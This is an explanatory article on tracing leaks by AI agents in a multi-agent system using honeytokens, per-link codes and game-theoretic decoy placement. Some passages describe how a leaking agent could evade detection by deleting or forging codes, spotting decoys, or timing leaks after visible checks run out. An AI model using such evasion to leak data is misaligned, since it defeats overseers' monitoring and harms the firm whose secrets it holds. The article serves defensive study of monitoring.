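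Each recipient gets every real record and a random half of the fakes. With N recipients, one fake in 2ᴺ reaches nobody, so if it leaks, it came from the sender. For each recipient, another one in 2ᴺ reaches only that recipient, and a leak of one of these fakes identifies that recipient as the source.

AuditShare uses a statistical test to identify colluders. People who leak without recipient R's help don't know which fakes R holds, so about half of the leaked fakes should be in R's copy. If R holds 14 of 20 leaked fakes, the p-value is 0.115, which is too high to accuse R at the usual threshold of 0.05. A much more lopsided split suggests that R took part.

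In simulations with six recipients and 20,000 fakes, Zhang and colleagues report identifying the leaker with more than 99.99% accuracy when 5% of its records leaked. Nine recipients needed about 200,000 fakes for the same accuracy, because each added recipient halves the number of fakes that each recipient alone holds. With 20,000 fakes, each of six recipients holds about 312 that no other recipient has, but each of nine holds only 39. A 5% leak would include none of those 39 about 13% of the time.

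The accuracy figure may also understate the risk to innocent recipients. The algorithm repeats the test for each combination of the other recipients and accuses anyone who fails even one test. If three of the six recipients leak only fakes that all three hold, each innocent recipient faces four tests and could fail at least one up to 19% of the time. A stricter threshold would fix this but require a larger leak before the system could accuse anyone.

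Half of every recipient's copy is fake, which would ruin the finance agent's totals. Inside one firm, the protection is hardly worth this damage to the data, because the security team has little reason to frame its own software. The protection matters more if the firm accuses the supplier. The firm could file a dated copy of its token register with a notary to prove that it had assigned a code to the supplier before the leak, but this would not prove that it had shared the code with no one else.

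### Origin and relay in a chain of agents

A distinct token identifies which copy leaked, but someone other than the agent that received that copy may have leaked it. In 2008 Elon Musk reportedly sent each Tesla employee a slightly different email to find out who was leaking. The company's general counsel then forwarded his own version to the staff, so anyone could leak that version without being identified.

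Backes and colleagues describe a similar problem with contractors. A company that held personal data on up to 108,000 Florida state employees passed it to a subcontractor, which passed it to another in India. When the data leaked, nobody could prove which of the three was responsible. In their solution, Lime, the sender embeds a hidden mark in the document at every transfer, recording the sender, the recipient and the time. After a leak, an auditor starts with the owner, whose mark identifies the next holder. That holder can clear itself by revealing the mark it added when it passed the document on. The auditor continues until a holder has no later mark to show, and blames that holder. When the sender is not trusted, Lime also uses oblivious transfer, so a sender trying to frame a recipient has to guess which version of each part of the document the recipient took. With 20 parts, the chance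 of guessing them all correctly is about one in a million.

The firm could apply this idea by giving each link between two agents its own code, a made-up reference number. Whenever one agent messages another, the harness would insert the code for that sender and recipient and record it in the register. Counting each direction separately, three agents have six links and 100 agents have 9,900. The harness should insert the codes because an agent can leave them out.

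The discount code K7Q2-88VD could have travelled from the finance notes to the purchasing agent by several routes. If shared memory also had its own code, each route would leave a different set of codes in the message to the supplier:

| Route | Codes in the message to the supplier |
|---|---|
| The finance agent sent it directly | Discount code, finance-to-purchasing code |
| The support agent relayed it | Discount code, finance-to-support code, support-to-purchasing code |
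| The purchasing agent read it in shared memory | Discount code, shared-memory code |
| A wrong file permission let the purchasing agent open the notes | Discount code only |

A missing code is weak evidence, because agents sometimes drop codes when they copy text. Suppose each agent keeps any given code 80% of the time. On the relayed route, the discount code passes through three agents, so it reaches the supplier 51% of the time. The finance-to-support code passes through two agents (64%), and the support-to-purchasing code passes through one (80%). If the codes survive independently, all three arrive together 26% of the time. Link codes are therefore better at showing who gave the text to the last holder than at showing where it started.

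If the firm keeps complete logs of its internal messages, searching them for the discount code may reveal the route without any link codes. Link codes help when the purchasing agent received the same text from two colleagues and the team needs to know which copy it passed on. They also help when the text leaves the firm. If the firm sends the same specification to two suppliers and a copy turns up at a competitor, the link code shows which supplier's copy it was. To trace it further, the firm would need that supplier to mark its own transfers, as in Lime.

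Lime blames the last holder because no holder had permission to publish. This rule does not suit the firm's agents, which must pass information on to do their work, so the team has to compare each link with the recipient's allowed set. If the support agent needed the finance notes to settle a complaint but the purchasing agent had no use for them, the leak began with the support agent, even though the discount code came from finance. The purchasing agent's message to the supplier was a second leak, but that agent may have had no way to know the text was confidential.

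A dishonest agent can also mislead investigators by deleting the code from the message it received, or by adding one from an old message to implicate another agent. Using a new code for every message makes the second trick easier to spot, because the register records which text each code accompanied.

### When the agents rewrite what they pass on

Lime does not cover data that a recipient derives from the original, such as totals or statistics, and Backes and colleagues tested it on images. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) points out that AI agents routinely summarise and translate what they read.

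An agent system can also keep the history outside the text. *Tracking and Limiting Unsupported Claim Propagation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) attaches a record to each claim, listing its source, its evidence and the agents it has passed through. In five-stage chains, claims kept their meaning better with these records than when agents sent text alone. The experiments used unsupported claims, not secrets, and left open whether the record stays intact along a complete chain. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (2026) proposes building signals into the multi-agent system so that an auditor can attribute work to particular agents when the logs are gone. According to *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey of such methods, no benchmark in its catalogue tests the whole chain from source to output, and the descriptions of existing systems do not show that tampering with the records would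 be detected.

Information can also influence an agent without appearing in anything it writes. *Ghost in the Agent* gives the example of an agent that runs a tool only if an email contains the word "urgent". The email determines whether the tool runs, but the agent passes on none of its text. Similarly, a purchasing agent that has seen the highest price its firm will pay might accept a bad offer just below it. The supplier would then learn something about the limit, even though the agent never sent a honeytoken code.

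## The game between a defender who plants decoys and an agent that may leak

Game theory can model the decisions of both the defender and the leaker. The defender can judge whether the damage a decoy might prevent justifies the resources it requires, and a leaker that knows about decoys can consider the risk of detection before it sends anything.

### A game with two choices each

Suppose the purchasing agent has a note of the highest price the firm will pay, and can either pass it to the supplier's agent or keep it. Before each negotiation, the security team either plants a decoy code in the note or doesn't. Neither the team nor the purchasing agent knows the other's choice when making its own. The team searches messages before delivery, so detecting a leak also stops it.

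The numbers below are invented, and the whole example is only an illustration.

- The leaker gains g = 10 from an undetected leak.
- The leaker loses f = 40 from a detected one.
- A decoy costs the defender c = 2, whether or not a leak occurs.
- An undetected leak costs the defender L = 100.
- A planted decoy exposes a leak with probability d = 0.8. For a single leaked item, the formula in *Caught in the Act(ivation)* gives d as k/(m + k) × (1 − β).

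It is not obvious what g and f mean for an AI agent. The gain might be a better result on its assigned task, and the loss might be shutdown or replacement. If the agent faithfully serves a dishonest principal, the gain and loss are the principal's, and the loss could be a lost contract.

If the defender plants a decoy and the leaker leaks, the leaker's expected payoff is 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 40 = −30. The defender loses 2 on the decoy and has a 20% chance of losing another 100, for an expected loss of 22.

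| | Leaker passes the note on | Leaker keeps the note |
|---|---|---|
| Defender plants | Leaker −30, defender −22 | Leaker 0, defender −2 |
| Defender does not plant | Leaker +10, defender −100 | Leaker 0, defender 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable. If the defender always plants a decoy, the leaker doesn't leak the note, and the decoy is a waste of money. If the defender stops planting, the leaker leaks, and the defender would do better to plant again. The only equilibrium is in mixed strategies, where each player chooses at random with fixed probabilities. Each player's probabilities must leave the other indifferent between its two options, because a player that did better with one option would always choose it.

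1. Let p be the probability that the defender plants. The leaker's expected gain from leaking is −30p + 10(1 − p), or 10 − 40p. Keeping the note gives 0, so the leaker is indifferent when p = 0.25.
2. Let q be the probability that the leaker leaks. Planting costs the defender 2 + 20q on average, and not planting costs 100q. The two are equal when 80q = 2, so q = 0.025.
3. The defender's expected loss is the same for both options, so it is 100 × 0.025 = 2.5.

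In symbols, the planting rate is g/(d(g + f)), the leak rate is c/(dL) and the expected loss is c/d. Of the expected loss of 2.5, decoys account for 0.5 and undetected leaks for 2.

The solution requires decoys good enough to deter leaking. If d were below g/(g + f), which is 0.2 here, the leaker would expect to gain from leaking even if the defender always planted decoys. The leaker would then always leak, and the defender would plant only to stop some of the leaks.

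Game theorists call this an inspection game. They began studying it in the 1960s, when the United States and the Soviet Union wanted to check each other's compliance with arms-control agreements. *Inspection and crime prevention* (Kolokoltsov, Passi and Yang, 2013) gives the same formula for how often an inspector should check someone who may break a rule, if each inspection has a fixed chance of missing the violation.

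### What changes the leak rate

The equilibrium leak rate does not depend on the penalty f. If the firm doubled the penalty to 80, the equilibrium planting rate would fall from 25% to about 14%, but the leaker would still leak 2.5% of the time and the defender would still lose 2.5. Kolokoltsov and colleagues credit the political scientist George Tsebelis with applying this result to crime, where a harsher penalty reduces policing in equilibrium but leaves the crime rate unchanged.

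The value of the secret does not affect the expected loss either. If L were 1,000, each leak would do ten times the damage, but leaks would happen a tenth as often. The defender can reduce its loss only by making decoys cheaper or better at exposing leaks. Halving c to 1 would halve both the leak rate and the loss.

The result about penalties depends on who collects them. In the model that Kolokoltsov and colleagues solve, the inspector keeps the fine, so a larger fine makes inspections more worthwhile and does lower the violation rate. The firm gains nothing from punishing its own agent, but it would gain as the inspector does if its contract let it collect damages from the supplier.

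It also depends on players who calculate. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (Ishikawa and Fontanari, 2025) simulates citizens and inspectors who copy peers with better results. In very large populations, crime and inspection rates circle around the equilibrium without settling. In finite ones, chance eventually drives the population to a state where everybody offends or nobody does. A crime-free ending was likely when penalties were either high or barely larger than the gain from crime, and medium penalties worked worst. When inspectors were extremely rare, the penalty no longer mattered.

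AI agents might copy one another's successes through shared memory, or a developer might retrain a model on the runs that scored best. If neither happens, a group of agents has no equivalent of this kind of imitation, and it is hard to say which result about penalties would apply.

The game model doesn't apply to an agent that leaks through carelessness, because its leak rate doesn't respond to the decoys. The defender should plant decoys every time if that rate is above c/(dL), or 2.5%, and never if it is below. At the 68.8% rate of leaks between agents in the *AgentLeak* tests, and with the invented costs above, planting every time would cut the expected loss from 68.8 to 15.8.

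### Announcing the planting rate

The defender can do better by moving first. In a Stackelberg game, a leader commits to a strategy and a follower sees it before choosing their own. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2017) note in *A Game-Theoretic Taxonomy and Survey of Defensive Deception for Cybersecurity and Privacy* that security models often make the defender the leader, because attackers are assumed to observe defences and react to them.

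Here the defender announces how often it plants, but not where. The table shows what happens if the leaker believes the announcement.

| Announced planting rate | Leaker's expected gain from leaking | Leaker's choice | Defender's expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10 | Leaks | 100 |
| 24% | 0.4 | Leaks | 81.3 |
| 26% | −0.4 | Keeps the note | 0.52 |
| 35% | −4 | Keeps the note | 0.70 |
| 100% | −30 | Keeps the note | 2.00 |

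If the defender plants decoys exactly 25% of the time, the agent is indifferent between leaking and not leaking. A rate just above that deters the leak and reduces the defender's loss to about 0.5, a fifth of its loss without commitment. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) proves that in games of this shape, the leader (here the defender) commits to the same probability as in the ordinary equilibrium, the follower (the agent) obeys the rule instead of randomizing between obeying and breaking it, and only the leader is better off.

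Aiming for the exact threshold is dangerous because of the sharp drop between 24% and 26%. The defender has to estimate g, f and d, and loses far more by underestimating the threshold than by overestimating it. The threshold would be 34% if the true g were 15, 33% if the true d were 0.6, and 45% with both errors. Even if the defender plants every time, it loses 2, compared with 2.5 in the game without commitment.

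Commitment also helps when the alarm comes too late to stop the message, for example when the team searches logs overnight. The defender then loses the full 100 even if it detects the leak. Without commitment, a decoy has no benefit once the leaker has made its choice, so the defender never plants and the leaker always leaks. A defender that has committed to 26% still deters the leak, and its loss stays at about 0.5. Von Stengel notes that the result under commitment holds however large the inspector's loss from a detected violation, because no violation takes place while the threat is in force.

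The promise is hard to keep because, once the leaker is deterred, the defender can save money by quietly planting nothing, and a leaker that expects this will leak. Von Stengel's solution is a "roulette wheel", a random device whose probabilities outsiders can verify. For the firm, the harness could make the draw automatically before each task, and an auditor could compare past draws with the token register.

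### What the leaker should know and what it should not

The saving depends on the leaker knowing the rate, or at least believing it is above the threshold. *Game-Theoretic Modeling of Stealthy Intrusion Defense against MDP-Based Attackers* (2026) compares three levels of attacker information, and its Stackelberg version assumes the attacker knows the defender's strategy perfectly. An AI agent may not have this knowledge. It can learn the planting rate only if somebody includes it in its instructions or training, or if it remembers what happened after earlier leaks.

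If the leaker wrongly thinks that decoys are rare, it will leak regardless of the real rate. At a real rate of 26%, the defender would then lose about 80, while planting a decoy every time would reduce the loss to 22. If the leaker overestimates the rate, the defender can deter it with fewer decoys, at least until the leaker learns the real rate.

A defender that doesn't know whether the leaker can see its strategy may be able to use the same strategy in either case. *Adaptive Honeypot Allocation in Multi-Attacker Networks via Bayesian Stackelberg Games* (Park and Dagher, 2025) cites a proof that in a broad class of security games, the best strategy to commit to is also an equilibrium strategy when the attacker cannot observe it. In the planting game, the defender's rate is about 25% either way, and only the leaker's response changes.

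The defender has to keep the placement of decoys secret even when the planting rate is public. If the purchasing agent could tell which notes contained a decoy, it would leak all the others. At a planting rate of 26%, it would leak 74% of the time without risk, and the defender would lose 74.5 on average. The defender can publish the rate and still hide the token register, just as a tax office can announce how many returns it audits without naming them.

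The defender also has to hide the fact that its decoys have run out. Von Stengel studied an inspector who has fewer inspections than periods and faces an opponent who can count the visits. Suppose there is one inspection for four periods, the penalty is four times the gain, and the opponent wants to break the rule once. The best plan gives each of the first three periods a one-in-eight chance of the inspection and the last period a five-in-eight chance. The opponent obeys the rule until it sees the inspection, then breaks the rule safely, so it succeeds whenever the inspection comes before the last period, which is three times in eight. A leaker could use visible checks, such as ones that each produce an error message, to decide when to wait and when to leak, but a silent search of messages gives it no such signal.

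### Dividing a few decoys among unequal targets

A firm with many secrets also has to decide which ones its decoys should imitate. The published models of this problem all describe intruders breaking into computer networks, not agents leaking to other agents. An intruder typically picks one machine to attack, whereas an agent can pass on a whole file at once.

In *Game Theoretic Model of Strategic Honeypot Selection in Computer Networks*, Píbil, Lisý and colleagues (2012) asked how valuable a honeypot should look. In their game, each real server starts with a random importance value. The defender sees these values and adds a fixed number of honeypots, choosing an apparent value for each. The attacker sees all the values in no particular order, knows how many machines are honeypots, and attacks one machine. The attacker gains the machine's value if it is real and nothing if it is a honeypot,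 and the defender loses the same amount.

Suppose the real servers are worth 4 and 3, and the defender makes its one honeypot look like a 5. A naive attacker goes for the 5, while a more suspicious one guesses that it is fake and takes the 4. An attacker that picks among the three at random is guaranteed an average of at least 2.33, which is what it gets in the worst case, when the 5 is fake. A honeypot that looked worth less than 1.5 would be wasted, because the attacker can already guarantee itself an average of 1.5 by picking at random between the 4 and the 3, even if the 4 is fake.

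An even smaller case from the paper has one real server, worth 1 or 2 with equal probability, and one honeypot. Without the honeypot, the attacker would gain 1.5 on average. If the defender always makes the honeypot look like a 2, the attacker knows that any 1 it sees is real, and it gains 1 on average. If the honeypot always copies the real server's value, the attacker has to guess which machine is real. It then gains an average of 0.5 when the server is worth 1 and 1 when it is worth 2, or 0.75 overall.

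For larger cases, Píbil and colleagues use linear programming, a standard method for finding the best value of a quantity under linear constraints. The program chooses the probability of each disguise so that the attacker's best response gains as little as possible. Its size grows exponentially with the number of machines, and the tests used five real servers, four importance values and up to five honeypots. The randomised disguises were clearly better than both simple rules tested. Giving every honeypot the highest value brought almost no benefit after the first one, and choosing values at random brought only a little. With few honeypots, the best strategy mostly imitated valuable servers. As the number grew, it imitated less valuable ones more often, but it very rarely imitated the least valuable.

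This suggests that the firm should put most decoys among its more valuable secrets, but not all beside the most valuable one. The comparison holds only if the leaker picks what to take by its apparent value. In a second version of the game, the attacker can test machines before choosing, which makes the most valuable disguise more important.

*A Novel Framework for Honey-X Deception in Zero-Sum Games* (2025) extends this kind of model by letting the defender manipulate what the attacker believes the payoffs are. In earlier honeypot games, the defender could only add fake targets.

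### How many decoys of each kind

Píbil and colleagues fixed the number of honeypots in advance. *Optimizing Vulnerability-Driven Honey Traffic Using Game Theory* (Anjum, Miah and colleagues, 2020) lets the defender choose the number, with a penalty for each decoy. Its system, Snaz, protects a network in which an intruder has taken over a switch, a device that forwards traffic, and silently reads what passes through it. Snaz sends fake traffic that appears to come from machines with known weaknesses. The machines don't exist, and any attempt to connect to one leads to a detector, so Snaz is a use alarm.

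If R real traffic flows and j fake ones show the same weakness, an attacker who picks one at random hits a real machine with probability R/(R + j). The chance of hitting a decoy is therefore j/(R + j), the same fraction as in the formula for leaked records. The defender commits to a random number of fake flows for each weakness, and the attacker picks the weakness with the highest expected gain or does not attack.

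The paper works through an example with two weaknesses and five real flows of each. A successful attack is worth 10 on the first and 20 on the second, while hitting a fake costs the attacker 5 or 10. A fake flow costs the defender 1 for the first weakness and 0.5 for the second. The defender sends one or two fakes of the first kind, with equal probability, and always three of the second, which is the maximum. The attacker does best by choosing the second weakness:

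5/8 × 20 − 3/8 × 10 = 8.75

The defender loses this 8.75 plus 3 for the fake traffic, a total of 11.75. Without any fakes it would have lost 20.

The defender in this example could do better by sending one fake of the first kind half the time and none the other half. An attack on the first weakness would then also be worth 8.75, so the attacker would gain nothing by switching, and the defender's total loss would fall to 10.75. Further decoys for the first weakness would cost money without reducing the value of the attacker's best option.

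Anjum and colleagues find the best mix with a linear program that includes a yes-or-no variable for each possible attack. They compared it with sending no decoys and with sending random numbers of them, using 100 randomly generated games with five weaknesses and 500 real flows for each weakness. The optimised strategy won in most settings, and its advantage was greatest when each decoy placed a moderate burden on the defender. Decoys were hardly worth using when that burden was very high, and when it was very low, large numbers of them worked well without optimisation. The best strategy sent more decoys for the more valuable weaknesses. The best ratio of decoys to real flows stayed about the same when the number of real flows changed, so a defender would not need to solve the game again each time traffic grew.

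The paper describes an attacker who knows that Snaz exists but not how the fake traffic is distributed, yet its mathematical program assumes an attacker who responds perfectly to that distribution. This makes the solution cautious if real attackers know less, but an attacker with wrong beliefs may not be deterred at all.

### Several attackers with unknown aims

In Park and Dagher's model, the defender faces several attackers at once and does not know their skills or targets. The network consists of machines joined by one-way links. To cross a link, an attacker needs at least one of a set of exploits, or methods of attack, each of which has a cost. More skilled attackers have more exploits and so more routes. Each attacker takes the route to its target with the lowest total cost.

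A machine's value falls with its distance from the targets. With the paper's discount factor of 0.4, a machine two steps from a target worth 20 counts for 3.2, and one three steps away for 1.28. Placing a honeypot costs 3, so the model concentrates them near the targets. Play then proceeds in rounds:

1. The defender starts with equal probabilities for all the types of attacker it considers possible.
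2. It watches which links the attackers cross and which honeypots they trigger, and updates the probabilities by Bayes' rule. An attacker who uses an expensive exploit, for example, cannot be a low-skilled one.
3. It works out the best random placement of honeypots, assuming that every attacker will respond in its own best interest. This step uses mixed-integer programming, which is linear programming with some variables restricted to whole numbers.
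4. It places the honeypots, observes the result and repeats the process.

Park and Dagher tried the method on a network of 15 machines with seven pairs of attackers. The most skilled attackers reached their targets in the first round and sometimes the second, but none succeeded after that. In larger tests, the method usually protected the network better than placing honeypots at random or on the most valuable machines, and it could handle networks of 500 machines.

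With only one honeypot, it sometimes did worse than both simple rules. The researchers attribute this to the first round, when the defender still considers every type of attacker equally likely and may put its only honeypot in the wrong place. The method needs information from early attacks, so it may not help much if a firm's first leak gives away its highest price. It also assumes that attackers are rational and their aims stay the same. An agent's aims may change with each task, so what the security team learned about the purchasing agent in one negotiation could mislead the team in the next.

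## Game models of recognisable decoys and partial leaks

In the planting game, the leaker could not tell a decoy from real data, and it either passed on the whole secret or kept it. In practice, however, an AI agent may notice that a customer record looks invented, and a purchasing agent can reveal something about its price limit without stating it. Other games cover these cases.

### Choosing how a decoy looks

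In a signalling game, one player knows something that the other has to guess. Here, chance first decides each item's type, real or decoy, and only the defender learns it. The defender then chooses how the item looks, which is the message. The other player sees the message, updates its belief about the type by Bayes' rule, and acts.

The usual solution is a perfect Bayesian equilibrium, in which each player chooses its best strategy given its beliefs, and those beliefs are consistent with the other player's strategy. In a separating equilibrium, an item's appearance reveals whether it is real or a decoy. In a pooling equilibrium, real items and decoys look the same. In a partially separating equilibrium, an item's appearance is some evidence of whether it is real, but not conclusive evidence.

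Thomas Carroll and Daniel Grosu applied this idea to honeypots in 2011. Their defender can disguise a honeypot as a real computer, or a real computer as a honeypot. The attacker can attack, withdraw, or pay to test the machine first. Pawlick and Zhu (2015), in *Deception by Design*, adapt the game and leave out the paid test. They use these payoffs:

| | Attacker attacks | Attacker withdraws |
|---|---|---|
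| Real computer | Attacker +15, defender −10 | Attacker 0, defender +1 |
| Honeypot | Attacker −22, defender +5 | Attacker 0, defender 0 |

This game has no separating equilibrium. If a computer's appearance revealed whether it was real or a honeypot, the attacker would attack only real computers, and the defender would gain by swapping the disguises. In the pooling equilibrium, the attacker ignores appearance and considers only h, the share of honeypots. The attacker expects to gain from attacking if 15(1 − h) is greater than 22h, so it attacks everything when h is below about 40.5% and nothing when h is above that.

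Just above that threshold, the attacker has only a very small incentive to hold back. With 41% honeypots, attacking everything would lower the attacker's payoff by only 0.17 per machine on average, but it would lower the defender's from 0.59 to −3.85. Pawlick and Zhu warn that a malicious attacker might accept the small loss to do the damage. An AI agent that slightly misjudges the risk could cause the same damage without malice. Raising the share of honeypots to 45% would add a safety margin and lower the defender's payoff only from 0.59 to 0.55.

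### When the attacker can detect decoys

Attackers have tools for recognising honeypots. One program, Honeypot Hunter, tests whether a suspicious server really forwards traffic. Other tests measure how long certain instructions take, because these run more slowly on the virtual machines that often host honeypots. Pawlick, Colbert and Zhu (2018), in *Modeling and Analysis of Leaky Deception using Signaling Games with Evidence*, mention further clues, such as desktop icons that nobody uses. An AI agent might similarly recognise a fake customer record because it shows no orders, or a fake access key because no program uses it.

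Pawlick and Zhu model this by adding a step between the message and the action. A detector examines the item and either gives a warning or stays silent, and this result is called the evidence. In one of their examples, the detector gives a warning for 80% of disguised machines, but also for 50% of undisguised ones.

The attacker now updates its belief twice, once for the look and once for the evidence. Suppose 35% of the machines are honeypots and all machines look real. After a warning, the probability of a honeypot is

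0.8 × 0.35 / (0.8 × 0.35 + 0.5 × 0.65) = 46%

Without a warning it is 18%. The threshold for attacking is still 40.5%, so the attacker withdraws after a warning and attacks otherwise.

But then the defender no longer wants every machine to look real. A disguised honeypot avoids triggering a warning, and so gets attacked, only 20% of the time. An undisguised honeypot triggers a false warning 50% of the time, and an attacker who takes the warning to mean that the machine is a real computer disguised as a honeypot will attack it. If the defender stopped disguising honeypots altogether, however, the attacker would start trusting appearances again. The result is a partially separating equilibrium, in which both sides randomise.

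Pawlick and colleagues give formulas for these mixed strategies. The formulas imply that, with this detector, the attacker attacks 62% of real computers and 38% of honeypots. The table compares the average payoffs per machine with and without the detector.

| Share of honeypots | Defender, no detector | Defender, detector | Attacker, no detector | Attacker, detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | −7.00 | −7.00 | 7.60 | 7.60 |
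| 35% | −4.75 | −3.08 | 2.05 | 3.04 |
| 45% | 0.55 | −2.31 | 0 | 1.27 |
| 55% | 0.45 | 0.45 | 0 | 0 |

When 35% of the computers are honeypots, the attacker's detector helps both sides. An attacker without a detector would attack every computer, but one with a detector avoids 38% of the real computers because it mistakes them for honeypots. The defender catches fewer attackers but still gains overall, because saving a real computer is worth 11 to the defender and catching an attacker is worth only 5. The detector would instead hurt the defender if catching an attacker were worth more than about 13. When 45% of the computers are honeypots, the detector hurts the defender, because an attacker without one would not attack at all.

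Pawlick and colleagues conclude that defenders should not always try to remove every sign of deception, since visible signs can deter. Imperfect decoys may therefore still help the firm when it has too few to deter a leaker by numbers alone, because an agent that suspects some of the discount codes are fake may pass on fewer real ones. When the firm has just enough decoys to deter leaks, though, making them recognisable could undo the deterrence.

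The defender's strategy also depends on the kind of detector. A detector that catches most disguises but gives many false warnings encourages the defender to show machines as what they are, while one that rarely gives false warnings but misses many disguises encourages it to disguise them. In an example where 28% of machines are honeypots and the detector catches 90% of disguises with a 30% false-warning rate, the defender disguises about half of its honeypots and 9% of its real computers.

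### Insiders with legitimate access

Unlike an outside intruder, an employee or the firm's finance agent has a legitimate reason to be on the network, so a defence that frightens everyone away from the data would also stop their work. *Duplicity Games for Deception Design with an Application to Insider Threat Mitigation* (Huang and Zhu, 2020) models a company that wants to deter harmful insiders without hindering useful ones.

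The defender in a duplicity game designs up to three things. A generator sets how often real servers and honeypots show each pattern of features, such as open ports or error messages. A modulator changes how worthwhile an action is, for example by lengthening the login procedure. A manipulator influences what insiders believe about the share of honeypots. The defender commits to the whole scheme in advance, as it did when it announced a planting rate, whereas in an ordinary signalling game it chooses which features a server shows after learning whether that server is real or a honeypot.

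The case study has two kinds of insider. Selfish insiders break rules to save time but mean no harm, and the company benefits when they use real servers. Adversarial insiders want to steal or sabotage.

| | Selfish insider | Adversarial insider |
|---|---|---|
| Opens a real server | Insider +1, company +1 | Insider +0.9, company −0.9 |
| Opens a honeypot | Insider −0.3, company −0.3 | Insider −1, company +1 |

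An adversarial insider stays out if it believes that more than 0.9/1.9, or 47%, of the servers are honeypots. A selfish insider stays out only if it believes that the share is above 1/1.3, or 77%.

Suppose the company has 40 real servers and 60 honeypots that all look alike. The adversarial insiders stay out, but the selfish ones open honeypots and cause pointless investigations. The company then makes 24 of the honeypots openly recognisable. Of the 76 servers that still look alike, 36 (47%) are honeypots, which is just enough to keep the adversarial insiders out. The selfish insiders now skip the marked honeypots, and the company's payoff rises by about a third. The firm could similarly label some decoy records so that its honest agents leave them out of sales totals.

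Signals like these do not always help. If all insiders' interests are exactly opposed to the company's, the best generator reveals nothing, because any information that changes an insider's choice helps the insider and harms the company. If their interests match the company's, the best generator reveals everything. The company has to choose a generator without knowing which kind of insider it has.

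Adding a login cost of 0.5 would lower the two thresholds from 47% and 77% to 21% and 38%, so the company could deter adversarial insiders with less than half as many honeypots. But a delay that annoys an employee may not deter an AI agent, so the company would need a restriction that affects the agent's task, such as a limit on how many records it can open.

In Huang and Zhu's simulations, the defender always gained by misreporting the share of honeypots, provided it also used the best generator. It gained most when it had no honeypots and insiders believed it had many. These results assume that insiders believe the report and cannot check it. Agents that read thousands of records and pool their findings in shared memory might discover that the decoys don't exist, and would have little reason to believe the next report.

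### When the payoff is the amount leaked

The games so far treat a leak as something that either happens or doesn't. In *Information Leakage Games*, Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues (2017) use the amount of information leaked as the payoff. In their examples, they measure this amount by the attacker's probability of guessing the secret in one try.

One example has a secret bit x, equally likely to be 0 or 1. The attacker submits a bit and sees the system's answer. The defender chooses between two programs. One returns 0 if the two bits match and 1 if they differ, and the other does the reverse. An attacker who knows which program ran can always work out x, so the payoff is 1 whatever the two players choose.

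Randomising between the programs can lower the payoff below 1, even though each program has a payoff of 1 on its own. In an ordinary game, the payoff would stay at 1. If the defender tosses a fair coin to choose the program and keeps the result secret, the answer is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever x is, so the attacker is right only half the time. If the coin is biased and selects one program with probability p, the attacker is right with probability p or 1 − p, whichever is larger.

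A decoy price can work in the same way. Suppose the firm's limit is either €80 or €100, and its notes always list both, with a coin toss deciding whether the real limit or the decoy comes first. A supplier that obtains the notes but not the result of the toss learns nothing about which is real. But the purchasing agent needs the result to negotiate, so it could leak that too.

### Why the payoff is convex and an equilibrium exists

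Let C_d describe the system under the defender's choice d, by giving the probability of each output for each secret. Let δ_d be the probability of that choice, and let V be the attacker's chance of guessing the secret after seeing the output. Alvim and colleagues prove that

V(Σ δ_d C_d) ≤ Σ δ_d V(C_d)

The left side is the attacker's chance when the defender's choice is hidden, and the right side is the attacker's average chance when the choice is visible. An attacker who sees the choice can ignore it, so seeing it cannot make the guess worse. The payoff is therefore convex in the defender's mixed strategy, meaning that on a graph, the attacker's chance lies on or below the straight line joining its values at any two of the defender's strategies.

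The attacker knows its own choice, so when it randomises, the payoff is the average of the payoffs from each choice, weighted by probability. The payoff is therefore linear, and so concave, in the attacker's strategy. Von Neumann's minimax theorem applies because it guarantees an equilibrium for a continuous payoff that is convex in the minimising player's strategy and concave in the maximising player's. Standard convex minimisation methods can then find the defender's best mix.

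### Why the best attack may be random

Another example in the paper shows why the attacker may have to randomise. Don wants to compare his wealth with Alice's without revealing his to her. Each has either 0 or 1 million. A trusted server asks Alice for her figure and sends Don a yes-or-no answer, which Alice intercepts. She can lie about her figure to learn more. Don secretly chooses which question the server answers. The table gives Alice's chance of guessing his wealth.

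| | Alice reports 0 | Alice reports 1 |
|---|---|---|
| "Does Don have at most as much as Alice?" | 1 | ½ |
| "Does Don have at least as much as Alice?" | ½ | 1 |

If Alice reports 1, for example, the answer to the "at most" question is always yes and tells her nothing. Let p be the probability that Don chooses "at most" and q the probability that Alice reports 0. Her chance of guessing correctly is

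q(1 + p)/2 + (1 − q)(2 − p)/2

If Alice always reports 0, Don can set p to 0 and limit her to being right ½ of the time. If she reports 0 at random half the time, the terms containing p cancel and she is right ¾ of the time whatever he does. Don can also limit her to ¾ by choosing at random, so this is the equilibrium. A supplier's agent that always tests the same price has the same weakness as Alice always reporting 0, because the firm can prepare for that one question.

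Randomising thus helps the defender in two ways, because the attacker cannot prepare for the defender's choice and finds the output harder to interpret. *Leakage and Protocol Composition in a Game-Theoretic Perspective* (Alvim, Chatzikokolakis and colleagues, 2018) separates these effects by comparing hidden choices with visible ones. If the attacker eventually sees the defender's choice, only the first benefit remains, and the attacker's expected success is the ordinary average over the defender's choices. In the secret-bit example, that success would rise from ½ back to 1. A leak of the token register would similarly weaken the decoy price.

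These games can quantify a partial leak, but they include no alarm or penalty. The firm could use them to choose what its agents reveal in a negotiation, but not to decide how many decoys to plant.

### Do AI agents play these games?

Collins, Xu and Brown (2024), in *Game-Theoretic Cybersecurity*, reviewed 80 papers that apply game theory to computer security. They found that the models give at least partial guidance but, as far as they know, practitioners hardly use them. About 76% of the models have only two players. Most assume that the players know each other's possible actions and payoffs, although a real defender rarely knows what an attacker wants or can do. The payoffs are often arbitrary numbers without units, like the +15 and −22 in the honeypot game. Collins and colleagues also found no paper that stated everything a player would need to know to use its model.

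AI agents add further difficulties, starting with carelessness. Huang and Zhu cite a database of security incidents in which 62% of insiders acted unintentionally. They leave unintentional insiders out of their game because incentives often cannot influence them. The scheduling agent that sent out a complete medical record belongs in this group.

Careless agents can still affect the game between the defender and calculating leakers. In the planting game, with its invented costs, planting a decoy is worthwhile whenever the overall leak rate exceeds 2.5%. Suppose 62% of the firm's agents are careless and leak 5% of the time. They alone bring the overall rate to 3.1%, so the defender should always plant, and a calculating leaker that understands this will never leak. The defender no longer needs to prove that it will keep its promise to plant, because the careless agents already give it a reason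 to do so.

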